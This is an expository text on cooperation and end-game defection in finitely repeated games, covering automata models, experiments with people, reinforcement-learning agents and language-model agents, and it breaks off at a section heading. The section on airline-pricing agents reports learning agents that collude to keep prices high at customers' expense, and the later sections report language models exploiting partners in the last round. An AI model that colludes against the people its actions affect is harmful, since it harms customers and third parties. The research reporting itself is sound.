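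Abraham Neyman, in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), limited the players' memory by modeling each player as an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's action, and the partner's action determines the next state. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

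An agent needs ten states to cooperate for nine days and defect on the tenth. While its partner keeps cooperating, it receives the same input every day, so it can track time only by entering a new state each day. If it returns to an earlier state before defecting, it repeats the same loop and never defects. An agent with nine states can defect on day nine at the latest, which earns it 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points against grim trigger, the same as cooperating throughout. So if neither agent has more than nine states, neither can gain by departing from grim trigger, and both can cooperate to the end.

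Cooperation can last even if only one agent has a limited memory. Suppose B has two states and A can count to ten. A cooperates until day ten and then defects, so A gets 32 points and B gets 27. B would like to defect first, but with only two states it would have to do so by day two and would get at most 16 points. B therefore does best by reciprocating, even though A will defect on the last day.

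A person can easily keep count of ten rounds, and a software agent can store a closing date in a few bytes. The model fits better where counting is hard for some other reason, such as when the agent has no clock and keeps no record between sessions.

### A last round in which punishment is possible

The remaining explanation keeps the players the same but gives the last round a second, worse equilibrium that can serve as a punishment, as in Magazinnik's two-round example. Suppose the ten-day contract ends with a handover on day eleven. If both agents attend, each gets 4 points. An agent that stays away gets 1, and one that attends alone gets 0. Both attending is an equilibrium, and so is both staying away. The agents can therefore agree to attend if neither has defected and to stay away otherwise. On day ten, cooperating brings 3 + 4 = 7 points and defecting brings 5 + 1 = 6, so both cooperate.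 They would lose even more by defecting earlier. For this to work, each agent must get over 2 points more when both attend than when both stay away, because defecting gains 2 points.

Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a general version of this in 1985. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) states that, with two players, the result requires the one-shot game to have, for each player, two equilibria that give that player different payoffs. Then, for any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself, a long enough game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that comes close to them. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because it has only one equilibrium. That equilibrium already gives each player the lowest payoff the other can force on it, so neither player can threaten anything worse.

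The handover has a problem too. If B defects on day ten, A is supposed to stay away on day eleven, but then A also loses 3 points. The two could agree to ignore the defection and both attend. If B expects this, the threat no longer deters B from defecting.

Milchtaich and Weiss suggest that cooperation itself can create the second equilibrium. In their model, each round of mutual cooperation makes the players put more weight on the average payoff and less on their own. After t − 1 rounds of cooperation, a player's own payoff has weight s^(t−1), where s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures selfishness. If A defects alone, the average payoff is 2.5, so defecting on day t is worth 2.5 + 2.5s^(t−1) to A, while cooperating is worth 3. By day ten, defecting is no longer attractive if s is below about 0.84, so each day of cooperation must remove at least 16% of the remaining weight on the player's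 own payoff. Two such players can cooperate on every day of the contract. This may describe colleagues who become friends, but if an agent's designer has fixed its payoffs, cooperating won't make it less selfish.

### What to believe after a move that no rational agent would make

Some critics think backward induction fails even without any of these changes. Their objection is easiest to see in the centipede game with the five one-dollar bills. According to backward induction, A takes two bills on the first move, which ends the game. If A takes only one, B has to decide what to do after a move that, according to the argument, a rational A would never make.

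B can end the game and get 2 dollars. If B passes, it gets 1 dollar if A then takes two bills, and 3 if A passes again. So B should pass if it thinks the chance of A passing again is above one half. If B regards A's first move as a slip, it will expect A to take two bills next time and should end the game. But B might equally conclude that A is an agent that tends to pass. B can't use the assumption that both are rational to decide which explanation is right, because that assumption has just turned out to be false, or at least doubtful.

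This matters at the first move. If A thinks B would draw the second conclusion, A can pass, wait for B to pass, and take 3 dollars instead of the 2 it would get by ending the game at once. Passing would then be rational for A, even though backward induction rules it out. The economist Ken Binmore argued in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that to work out what is rational, a player must know what would happen after an irrational move, and a definition of rationality alone doesn't settle that. Philip Reny showed in *Common Belief and the Theory of Games with Perfect Information* (1993) that in games like the centipede, common belief in rationality can't hold at every point of the game.

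*The Backward Induction Paradox* (Pettit and Sugden, 1989) applied the objection to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players may begin with a common belief that both are rational, but either can destroy it by cooperating on day one. The induction works only if that belief survives, so the players can't use it to show that cooperating on day one would be pointless.

Robert Aumann defended the argument in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995). He proved that in games where players move in turn and see every earlier move, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. He defined a rational player as one with a sensible plan for every decision it might face, including decisions that never arise, and he judged those plans by what the player knows before the game begins. The critics instead judge B's plan by what B would believe if A had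 passed. Aumann doesn't have to say what B would believe then, because under his assumptions A takes two bills and B never has to decide. His theorem is valid, but it applies only to players who start with common knowledge of rationality, and he didn't claim that real players do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, another argument for defection avoids the dispute because it doesn't require anyone to interpret a surprising move. It assumes that each agent correctly predicts the other's plan. On the last day that either agent might cooperate, one that does so gets nothing for it later, since nobody cooperates afterwards, and would do better to defect. Milchtaich and Weiss use this reasoning to show that there can be no such last day, and so no cooperation at all. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, notes that the conclusion holds even for correlated equilibria, in which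 the players may coordinate through a shared random signal.

The critics are therefore right that rationality alone doesn't tell A what B will do. But if A and B predict each other correctly, perhaps because they have played many similar games or read each other's code, they can't sustain cooperation in equilibrium unless one of the assumptions changes. Kreps and colleagues change one by representing A's uncertainty about B, which the critics pointed out, as a probability.

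### Students learning to play ten-round games

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 economics and business students each play 25 games of ten rounds, changing partners after every game. If the payoffs are rescaled so that each player gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, a player who defected against a cooperator got 6.4 and the cooperator got −1.4. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices over an intercom, and wrote down their reasons. They believed they would never meet the same partner twice, although each had only five possible partners.

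In the first game, only 2 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then both defected in every round after the first defection. In the thirteenth game 16 pairs did, and over the last five games 96% did. The average round in which students planned to first defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, counting a student who planned never to defect as 11. It fell in all six groups of students, from 7.8 to 5.5 in the group where it fell fastest and from 10.2 to 9.0 where it fell slowest.

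Selten and Stoecker explain the shift with a simple learning rule. A student whose partner defected first sometimes plans to defect one round earlier in the next game. A student who defected first sometimes plans to wait a round longer, because the partner might have gone on cooperating. Students moved against this rule in only 21 of 585 cases.

Selten and Stoecker argue that their results count against the theory of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts that players will defect only late in every game, including the first. The students instead had to learn to cooperate before they learned to defect at the end. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to the assumption that beginners play an equilibrium, because students who don't yet know how many of the others reciprocate can't work out how long to wait before defecting. Selten and Stoecker also reject the explanation that the students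 simply liked cooperating, since most of them defected once it was to their advantage.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. As players gained experience with the ten-round games, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last. This seems to contradict Selten and Stoecker.

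Embrey and colleagues resolved the contradiction by reanalysing five earlier experiments with 340 participants, Andreoni and Miller's among them, and adding their own. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on threshold strategies. In Andreoni and Miller's data, 29% of play was consistent with a threshold strategy in the first game and 79% in the last. As players settle, they stop defecting in early rounds, so the average first defection comes later. Their thresholds then start to move earlier, so an experiment that stops too soon shows only the rise in cooperation.

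Their new experiment also tested the common idea that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. It combined two lengths, four and eight rounds, with two sets of payoffs, one harsher on cooperators. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player needed the same confidence, about 41%, that the partner would play grim trigger and not constant defection in the eight-round game with harsh payoffs as in the four-round game with mild ones. If the number of reasoning steps mattered, the students should have cooperated more in the longer of these two games. First-round cooperation was about 49% in both during the first fifteen games and did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. A longer game encourages cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating.

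This counts against explanations based on limited counting or limited reasoning, at least in games this short. The students also clearly knew which round was the last. In the second half of the experiment, 88% cooperated in the first round of the eight-round game with mild payoffs, and only 3% did in the last.

Radner's idea has stronger support. In that same version, most plans earned about the same against the students' actual behaviour, so students who waited too long to defect lost little and had little reason to change. In simulations, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience. When Embrey and colleagues gave the simulated students from this version the harsh payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. The theory of Kreps and colleagues has weaker support. Some students were more cooperative than others, as the theory requires, but removing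 the most cooperative ones from the simulations had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation unraveled. The students' beliefs about their partners also changed a great deal from game to game, which the theory doesn't cover.

### Taking turns with a growing pot

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), people playing for a growing pot of money did not behave as backward induction predicts.

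McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation resembles that of Kreps and colleagues. A few players are altruists who like to see the pot grow, and everyone knows that their partner might be one. A selfish player can therefore pass in the hope that the partner is an altruist and will pass back a larger pot. Passing can also work against another selfish player, who may mistake the passer for an altruist and pass once in order to exploit them later, as Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science (1994) explains. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5% of their participants were altruists, which was enough to give the others a reason to wait. The magazine also reports that Caltech students took the money sooner than students at Pasadena City College.

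A follow-up experiment, *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996), raises doubts about whether altruism explains the passing. The pot never grew, so passing could not make the two players richer as a pair, and taking the money at once was also the fair outcome. Altruists therefore had no obvious reason to wait, but participants still often passed. Some of the passing in the original game may likewise have been error, or an attempt to profit from other people's errors. This still fits the broader idea behind the theory of Kreps and colleagues, that players can't count on a rational partner, but it doesn't fit the specific claim that irrational players are kind.

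Experiments with chess players, who are very good at thinking ahead, have produced conflicting results. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found that every grandmaster in its experiment stopped the centipede game at the first opportunity. Levitt, List and Sadoff tried to replicate this in *Checkmate* (2011), but none of their sixteen grandmasters stopped at the first opportunity. Grandmasters can carry out the backward induction, but whether it is wise to act on it depends on what they expect the other player to do.

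A reputation has no further use in the last round, or in a game played only once, so cooperation there is hard to explain without some kind of altruism. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) tried to separate the two motives in *Cooperation without Reputation*. They found cooperation in one-shot games, which altruism can explain but reputation can't, though neither an altruism model nor a reputation model accounted for all of their results. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's ten-round games and found that 20% of last-round choices were cooperative in the first game and 27% in the final one. Those rates are far higher than in most other experiments, and the gain from defecting was also unusually small.

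### Twenty days of play

In the 400-game experiment by Mao and colleagues, 36 of 94 people refused to defect first, and unraveling stopped after about a week. The cooperation rate over all rounds stayed above 84%.

Two further checks support the researchers' count of reciprocators. Between 15% and 20% of games had no defection, which requires two reciprocators to meet. If 40% of players are reciprocators and players are paired at random, this should happen in 16% of games. In a survey afterwards, 38 people said they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did, and 33 of them were among the 36 reciprocators the researchers had identified from how people played. A shorter experiment would have overestimated the number of reciprocators, because some people started out reciprocating but gave up after partners repeatedly exploited them in the final rounds.

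This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that reciprocators make it worthwhile for selfish players to cooperate, though reciprocators were far more common here than the theory requires. Radner's explanation also helps account for the result. Suppose, with this experiment's payoffs and S at −1, that 40% of players never defect first and the rest defect from round nine on. A player who starts defecting in round eight instead of round nine raises their average total from 27.6 points to 28, and such a small gain over ten rounds is easy to overlook.

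Reciprocators played a much larger role in the simulations by Mao and colleagues than in those by Embrey and colleagues, partly because the two teams modelled them differently. Mao and colleagues assumed that reciprocators never change their strategy, however often others exploit them. Embrey and colleagues estimated a separate learning process for each student, so their cooperative students could gradually learn to defect. The twenty-day experiment suggests that some people don't change their strategy, at least over a month.

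The breaks between sessions may also have helped sustain cooperation. Cooperation in round nine was about 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before, and in round ten about 14 points higher. So cooperation partly recovered overnight. The simulations by Mao and colleagues did not reproduce this recovery, and the experiment can't show how far defection would have spread if people had played all 400 games without a break.

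## Reinforcement learning agents in games of fixed length

Selten and Stoecker's students learned to defect near the end by playing one ten-round game after another. A reinforcement learning agent can learn the same thing without reasoning about its partner. It plays many episodes (complete runs of the game), estimates how many points each action leads to, and corrects its estimates after every move. If those estimates depend on how many rounds are left, trial and error alone can start the unraveling.

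### How the last day changes the day before

Suppose A uses Q-learning, one of the simplest methods. For each situation and each action, A stores a value, which is its estimate of the points it will collect from now until the contract ends if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. After each day A calculates a target and moves the stored value part of the way towards it:

- on day ten, target = today's points
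- on any earlier day, target = today's points + the value of the best action tomorrow

The situation has to include the time remaining, because the same position is worth less when there is less time to collect points from it, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains. Here a situation consists of the day and whether either agent has defected yet. The table gives the values A eventually learns for the last three days if neither agent has defected so far and B never forgives a defection.

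| What B does | Day 8: defect / cooperate | Day 9: defect / cooperate | Day 10: defect / cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocates to the end | 7 / 11 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 3 |
| Defects on day ten | 7 / 9 | 6 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Defects from day nine | 7 / 5 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Defects from day eight | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

In the first row, A learns to defect on day ten only. If cooperation lasts until day ten, A gets 5 points that day by defecting. Cooperating on day nine therefore gives A 3 + 5 = 8 points over the two days, while defecting on day nine gives it 5 + 1 = 6. If B's strategy is fixed, A never has a reason to defect earlier. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a partner with a fixed, finite set of rules is part of the environment, so ordinary dynamic programming finds the best reply.

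If B is learning too, it will also discover that defecting on day ten earns more points. That puts A in the second row, where reaching day ten with cooperation intact is worth only 1 point. The value of cooperating on day nine falls from 8 to 4, below the 6 points for defecting, so A starts to defect on day nine. Once B does the same, A is in the third row, and cooperation breaks down on day eight in the same way. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a value function like this one to prove that defection is the only subgame-perfect outcome of a game of known length in which donors give up some of their own payoff to help others.

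Two learners may not go through these rows in order. At the start of training, both choose more or less at random. If each flips a coin every day, the chance that they reach day ten without a defection is 1 in 262,144, so A learns almost nothing about the end of a cooperative contract. It does learn that, against a random partner, defecting earns an average of 3 points a day and cooperating earns 1.5. Two learners may therefore settle on constant defection before they have established any cooperation that could unravel. An observer who sees them defect in every round can't conclude that the known end caused it.

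### Agents that cannot see the date

An agent that doesn't know the date has to assign the same value to situations that differ only in how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a single-agent game. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump once into a trap, where it gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point on every later step. An agent that sees the time remaining can learn the best plan, which is to stay until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't see it does best by never jumping, if the game has more than one step. Defecting on a reciprocator is similar, since it raises the agent's total score only when few or no days remain.

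Suppose A can't see the date and cooperates with a reciprocator throughout the ten-day contract. Every day looks the same to A, and one update in ten comes from the last day, which has no future reward. A's estimate of the value of cooperating settles at 30, the solution to V = 3 + 0.9V. A would learn the same value in an open-ended contract with a continuation probability of 0.9. The most A can earn against this partner is 30 points, by cooperating throughout, whereas an agent that sees the date can earn 32.

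If every contract lasts ten days, an agent with a memory can work out the end date by counting the days, even if the date is hidden from it. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is as informative as remaining time when the length never varies.

Developers often cut training into short episodes for convenience, even when the task itself has no end. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the next situation to the target even at the cut-off. If A discounts each later day by a factor of 0.9, its target for cooperating on day ten is then 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and its target for defecting is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. A has no reason to defect on day ten because its targets include the value of later days.

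The difference was clear in experiments with a simulated one-legged robot that earns points for moving forward. When trained with a visible time limit, the robot learned to throw itself forward and fall over just before time ran out. When trained with the corrected cut-off in episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. These tasks involved a single agent, so they show how a time limit affects learning but not how it affects a partner. If a contract does end on day ten, an agent trained with the corrected cut-off would give up 2 points against a reciprocator and would still be exposed to defection by a partner trained to see the date.

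### Ticket sellers with a departure date

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, trained pairs of agents in a game whose end they could foresee. Each agent played an airline selling seats on the same route and set its price 20 times before departure. Cooperating here means keeping prices high, which is collusion at the customers' expense, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. By backward induction, both should charge the competitive price of 1.69 from the start, even though their joint profit would be highest if both charged 1.93.

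The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents with each of two standard learning methods. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of values, and PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the probability of each action directly. They measured collusion on a scale from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits). Both kinds of agent began by competing, as expected when the partner's moves are still mostly random. Prices then rose as the agents experimented less and became more predictable to each other. Over the last tenth of training, collusion averaged 0.23 for the DQN pairs and 0.43 for the PPO pairs.

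After training, the DQN agents raised their prices gradually during an episode, and then both cut them near the end. They had learned that nobody could punish a late price cut, but defection hadn't spread back to the start of the episode. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that agents are unlikely to discover the whole backward induction argument through exploration that is often random. When the researchers removed the limit on seats, the DQN agents charged high prices from the first step and still defected late.

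The PPO agents, by contrast, started with high prices, gradually undercut each other, and returned to the collusive level by the end of the episode. In theory, either agent could have earned more by undercutting in the last step, so these pairs had not reached an equilibrium. A known final step therefore doesn't reliably lead learning agents to defect near the end, even when both can observe the time.

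One test hid the time step from the agents, and collusion fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN. It should have risen if knowing when the game would end had been the main obstacle to collusion. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the agents could still get a rough idea of the time from the number of seats left. The measure also averages over the whole episode, so it can't show whether the late price cuts disappeared.

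Other results fit the theory better. Longer episodes led to more collusion with both methods, presumably because they leave more time to punish a price cut. But the punishment was mild, since when the researchers forced one DQN agent to cut its price at the first or ninth step, that agent roughly broke even over the episode and the other lost 0.2% of its profit. Collusion also depended on each agent being able to learn how its particular partner behaved. PPO agents that learned from very many parallel episodes competed throughout, probably because the added noise made it hard to detect how the partner was adapting.

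### Drawing the length of each episode at random

Developers can avoid a known last round by drawing the length of each training episode at random. In *AI4GCC*, Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023) proposed this for AI for Global Climate Cooperation, a competition on climate agreements. Entrants designed negotiation rules for a simulator in which learning agents represented countries and every episode had the same length. Jiralerspong and Gidel argued that a fixed length eliminates cooperative equilibria, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the simulator might make good negotiation rules look bad. They suggested drawing lengths from a geometric distribution, so that each round, once reached, has the same chance of being the last.

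They did not test the proposal, and the argument may not carry over fully to the simulator. Countries there can reward and punish each other through trade, and if the last step has a good and a bad equilibrium, they can keep cooperating even when they know when the game ends. The simulator also has an end effect unrelated to defection. Countries divide their output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions, and only consumption earns reward directly. In the last step, even a country alone in the world would stop investing and cutting emissions, because neither could earn it any reward later. A researcher who saw emissions rise at the end would have to separate this effect from free riding.

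Jiralerspong and Gidel also proposed a test that would detect end-game defection. After training, the researchers freeze all the agents, replace one with a new agent, and train only the new one. If it earns much more than the agent it replaced, the original outcome wasn't an equilibrium. If the frozen agents reciprocate in a fixed-length game, the new agent should learn to defect in the last round.

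Random endings are common in research on multi-agent learning. Several games in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests from DeepMind, run for a minimum number of steps and then have a fixed chance of ending at regular intervals. Because the exact end is unknown, results from such games provide little evidence about how agents behave when they know the end in advance.

Learning agents often fail to cooperate even when the game has no known end. Jiralerspong and Gidel trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma with no last round. Two agents learning together quickly learned to always defect. An agent trained against tit for tat learned to cooperate regardless of what had happened in the previous round, which worked well with that partner but would let any defector exploit it.

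*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning agents with people in twelve versions of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, which combined three rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors. Cooperation was possible in equilibrium in all but one version. The agents could see past moves but not the round number. With the standard settings, they cooperated less than people in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The comparison was less clear for agents that experimented more, as they cooperated more than people when future rewards counted heavily and the reward for mutual cooperation was very high.

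Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents to reciprocate. Each training episode of the prisoner's dilemma had a 0.1 probability of ending after every step. (Adding 1 to each payoff gives the game used here, with S at −1.) Ordinary selfish agents converged to constant defection, although a continuation probability of 0.9 is easily high enough to support cooperation. Baker then made the agents share part of their rewards during training. The shares changed at random between episodes, and each agent saw only a noisy version of them. An agent that can't be sure whether its partner is a friend has to judge by the partner's actions, so it has a reason to learn to respond to them.

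These agents kept cooperating with each other when Baker removed the shared rewards and told them so, and they defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. They learned to reciprocate only if the two agents had different information during training. When both received the same noisy observations, they converged to constant defection. The method resembles the theory of Kreps and colleagues, which Baker cites, in that doubt about the partner makes reciprocating worthwhile.

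Baker's tests lasted exactly ten steps, but the agents saw only the number of the current step and had no way of knowing that the tenth would be the last. Knowing this would have mattered because the agents shared rewards. With these payoffs, an agent does better by cooperating in the last round, whatever its partner does, if its partner's reward makes up more than a third of its own. An agent with no share in its partner's reward does better by defecting. So if Baker had trained the agents with a visible end date, they could have learned to cooperate in the last round with partners whose rewards made up enough of their own, and to defect on everyone else.

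An agent trained only on games that end at random has never faced a known end date, so it may cooperate to the end of a contract that has one. It may stop cooperating if it keeps learning from its contracts, since the first row of the table then applies again. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents built on language models can also learn from practice games to defect at the end, as some did in the last round of three-round games.

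### Influencing how the partner learns

Some methods let an agent account for its partner's learning. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best known of them, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in 2017. A LOLA agent predicts what its partner's strategy will be after the next round of learning and chooses the strategy that will do best against it, whereas an ordinary learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat. Two later methods, Advantage Alignment and learning-aware policy gradients, both presented at a conference in 2025, also account for the partner's learning but don't need the second derivatives that LOLA does.

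If A looks only at day ten, predicting how B learns gives it no reason to cooperate. Let x be the chance that A cooperates that day. B gains 2 points by defecting if A cooperates and 1 point if A defects, so on average B gains

2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x

The more A cooperates, the more strongly B learns to defect. A LOLA agent takes this into account, so with these payoffs it has even more reason to defect on day ten than an ordinary learner has.

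A can do better by making its behaviour on day ten depend on what B did earlier. Suppose A cooperates on day ten only if B cooperated on day nine. B then gets 3 + 5 = 8 points over the two days by cooperating first and defecting on the last day, and 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting on both. Once B has learned to cooperate on day nine, A gets 3 points that day and nothing on day ten, which is better than the 2 points it would get from mutual defection on both days. If A applies the same rule to the whole contract and B learns to cooperate on the first nine days, A ends up with 27 points and B with 32, compared with 10 each if cooperation unravels.

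This works only if B has many contracts with A and keeps learning from them. If they have a single contract and B's training is already over, B can't learn anything from A's choice on day ten. If the series has a known length, shaping B only moves the problem from the end of each contract to the last contract, where A can get 30 points by defecting on day nine and no longer has any reason to hold back.

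Friedrich and colleagues warn that sellers able to influence each other's learning might harm others by colluding more strongly or exploiting other firms in the market.

### Partners that no method can learn to cooperate with

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every partner that also adapts, even if the partner always forgives. In their setting, A and B repeat the same game forever, and A knows the payoffs but not B's strategy. The proof uses a game in which each agent chooses one of N actions, and A gets 1 point if the choices match and nothing if they don't. A's regret is how far its long-run average score falls short of what it would have got by always playing the best single action, with B responding to that choice.

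Loftin and Oliehoek first had to exclude partners that never forgive. Suppose B rewards A only if A always chooses one particular action, and punishes A forever after any other choice. If A doesn't know which action B rewards, its first move may permanently lose it that reward, and no learning method can prevent this. They therefore consider only partners with which A, whenever it settles on an action for good, will eventually average as much as if it had chosen that action from the beginning.

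The requirement doesn't save A. If there are at least three actions, then for any learning method there is a forgiving B that leaves A with a regret of at least about

½ × ((N − 2)/N)²

This comes to 0.06 points a round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

In the proof, B exploits the way A experiments. If A's method eventually settles on one action, B plays at random until A has almost certainly settled. B then starts to match A, but only on an action that A was unlikely to settle on. If A's method never stops experimenting, B works out how long A is likely to stay with each action before trying another. B plays at random for that long and would start matching A only afterwards, when A has usually moved on. In both cases A mostly gets the 1/N that it would get from a random partner. The formula combines the two cases to cover methods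 that decide at random whether ever to settle. For those methods, B's strategy in the proof may be one that no computer could carry out, and whether some computable method could succeed against every computable partner remains an open question.

The theorem concerns a game with no last round, so it doesn't directly address end-game defection. It does show that A can't rely on learning about B during play. In the ten-day contract, A also faces the kind of partner that Loftin and Oliehoek had to exclude, one with whom a single experimental defection permanently ends cooperation. Watching B doesn't help much either, because an agent that plans to defect late looks like a reciprocator until it defects. A still needs B's code or B's record with other partners.

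The theorem does not rule this out, because it allows B to follow almost any forgiving strategy. If A can narrow B's strategy down to a few candidates, it can calculate a good reply to them. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two assumptions that would reduce the number of candidates, namely that B adapts to A only when it expects to gain more than it would from a simpler strategy, and that B reasons only a limited number of steps about what A will do.

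## What language-model agents do in the last round

The learning agents in the previous section had to play a game many times before its end affected their behaviour. A language-model agent receives the rules and the moves so far as text and replies with its next move, so it can read the end date in its instructions. Its training text probably includes published game theory, so it may have encountered the backward induction argument before it plays.

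In experiments, some language-model agents cooperate in the last round, some defect only in that round, and some defect from the start. Their behavior depends on the model, its exact version and the wording of the prompt.

### Three patterns over ten rounds

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players pay into a shared pot. The prompt described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves, and gave the current round and the total number of rounds. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for cooperating and defecting. The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated, as a percentage of their ten-round cooperation games.

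| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0 |
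| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso describes three types of agent. "Terminal cooperators", such as the two Claude Opus models, still cooperate in more than half of their games in round ten. "Strategic exploiters", such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate in more than half of their games in round nine but in fewer than 10% in round ten. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate in fewer than 20% throughout. People with some practice usually behave more like the strategic exploiters.

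Some models with a clear last-round effect fit none of the three types. Cooperation fell to zero or close to it in the last round for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither had reached the required 50% in round nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost half of its remaining cooperation in the last round, while Sonnet 4.6 lost none.

With these payoffs, Gemini 3 Pro's timing is the best possible against grim trigger. The model cooperated at the same rate in round nine as in round eight, so there is no sign that it reasoned back from the last round to defect in round nine as well. Affonso compares its behaviour with the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a reciprocator before exploiting its partner. That could explain the cooperation in the first nine rounds. Defecting in round ten gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so the theory isn't needed to explain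 it.

### What the percentages combine

The nine-point gap between the two Opus models in round nine and the 57% in round ten are hard to interpret without knowing who the models played against. Nine of the larger models, including all the Opus and Sonnet versions in the table, GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini Pro models, played only against scripted opponents, of which there were thirteen in the prisoner's dilemma. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and others followed rules such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The percentages are averages over all thirteen.

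Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Its fall from 100% could therefore be entirely retaliation rather than a response to the game ending. Affonso also reports that the larger Claude models cooperated 100% of the time, and therefore in the last round, against the opponent that always cooperates in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Each model played that opponent only once in that game, but the result suggests that 57% understates how often Opus 4.6 cooperates at the end with a partner that has never defected.

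Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of its games in round nine, then defected against every opponent in round ten. Retaliation can't explain the drop. The model almost never cooperated with an opponent that had just defected, so most of the opponents it cooperated with in round nine must have been cooperating too.

The late defection also lowers Gemini 3 Pro's score for reciprocity. Affonso finds that Gemini cooperated 78% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, compared with 93% for Opus 4.6. Gemini's average includes round ten, when it never cooperated. If opponents cooperated as often in round nine as in earlier rounds, excluding round ten would raise Gemini's figure to about 87%.

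The ten games also differ in their incentives. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points and the cooperator gets 0, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round. This is more than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation, but taking turns would count as a cooperation rate of 50%. In another game, players harvest a shared resource and all get nothing if they take more than 70 units in total. If two players take 35 units each, neither can gain by taking more or less, so a known last round gives them no reason to change what they take.

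Affonso gives conflicting figures for the number of games. The study lists 72 cooperation games for Opus 4.6 and between 56 and 90 for each of the other large models, but one passage gives only seven for each, which would make the percentages almost worthless. The higher count fits Opus 4.6's 56.9%, which is 41 out of 72 and can't be a fraction of seven. If the 72 games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 45% to 68%. For Gemini 3 Pro, with no cooperation in 61 games, it is zero to about 6%.

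Another problem with comparing large and small models is that the sixteen mostly cheaper models also played against each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 40% of rounds and Opus 4.6 in 72%. But Haiku's opponents had cooperated in the previous round only half the time, compared with 72% of the time for Opus 4.6's opponents. Part of the gap therefore comes from how often each model's opponents cooperated.

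### "Exactly ten rounds" and "at least ten rounds"

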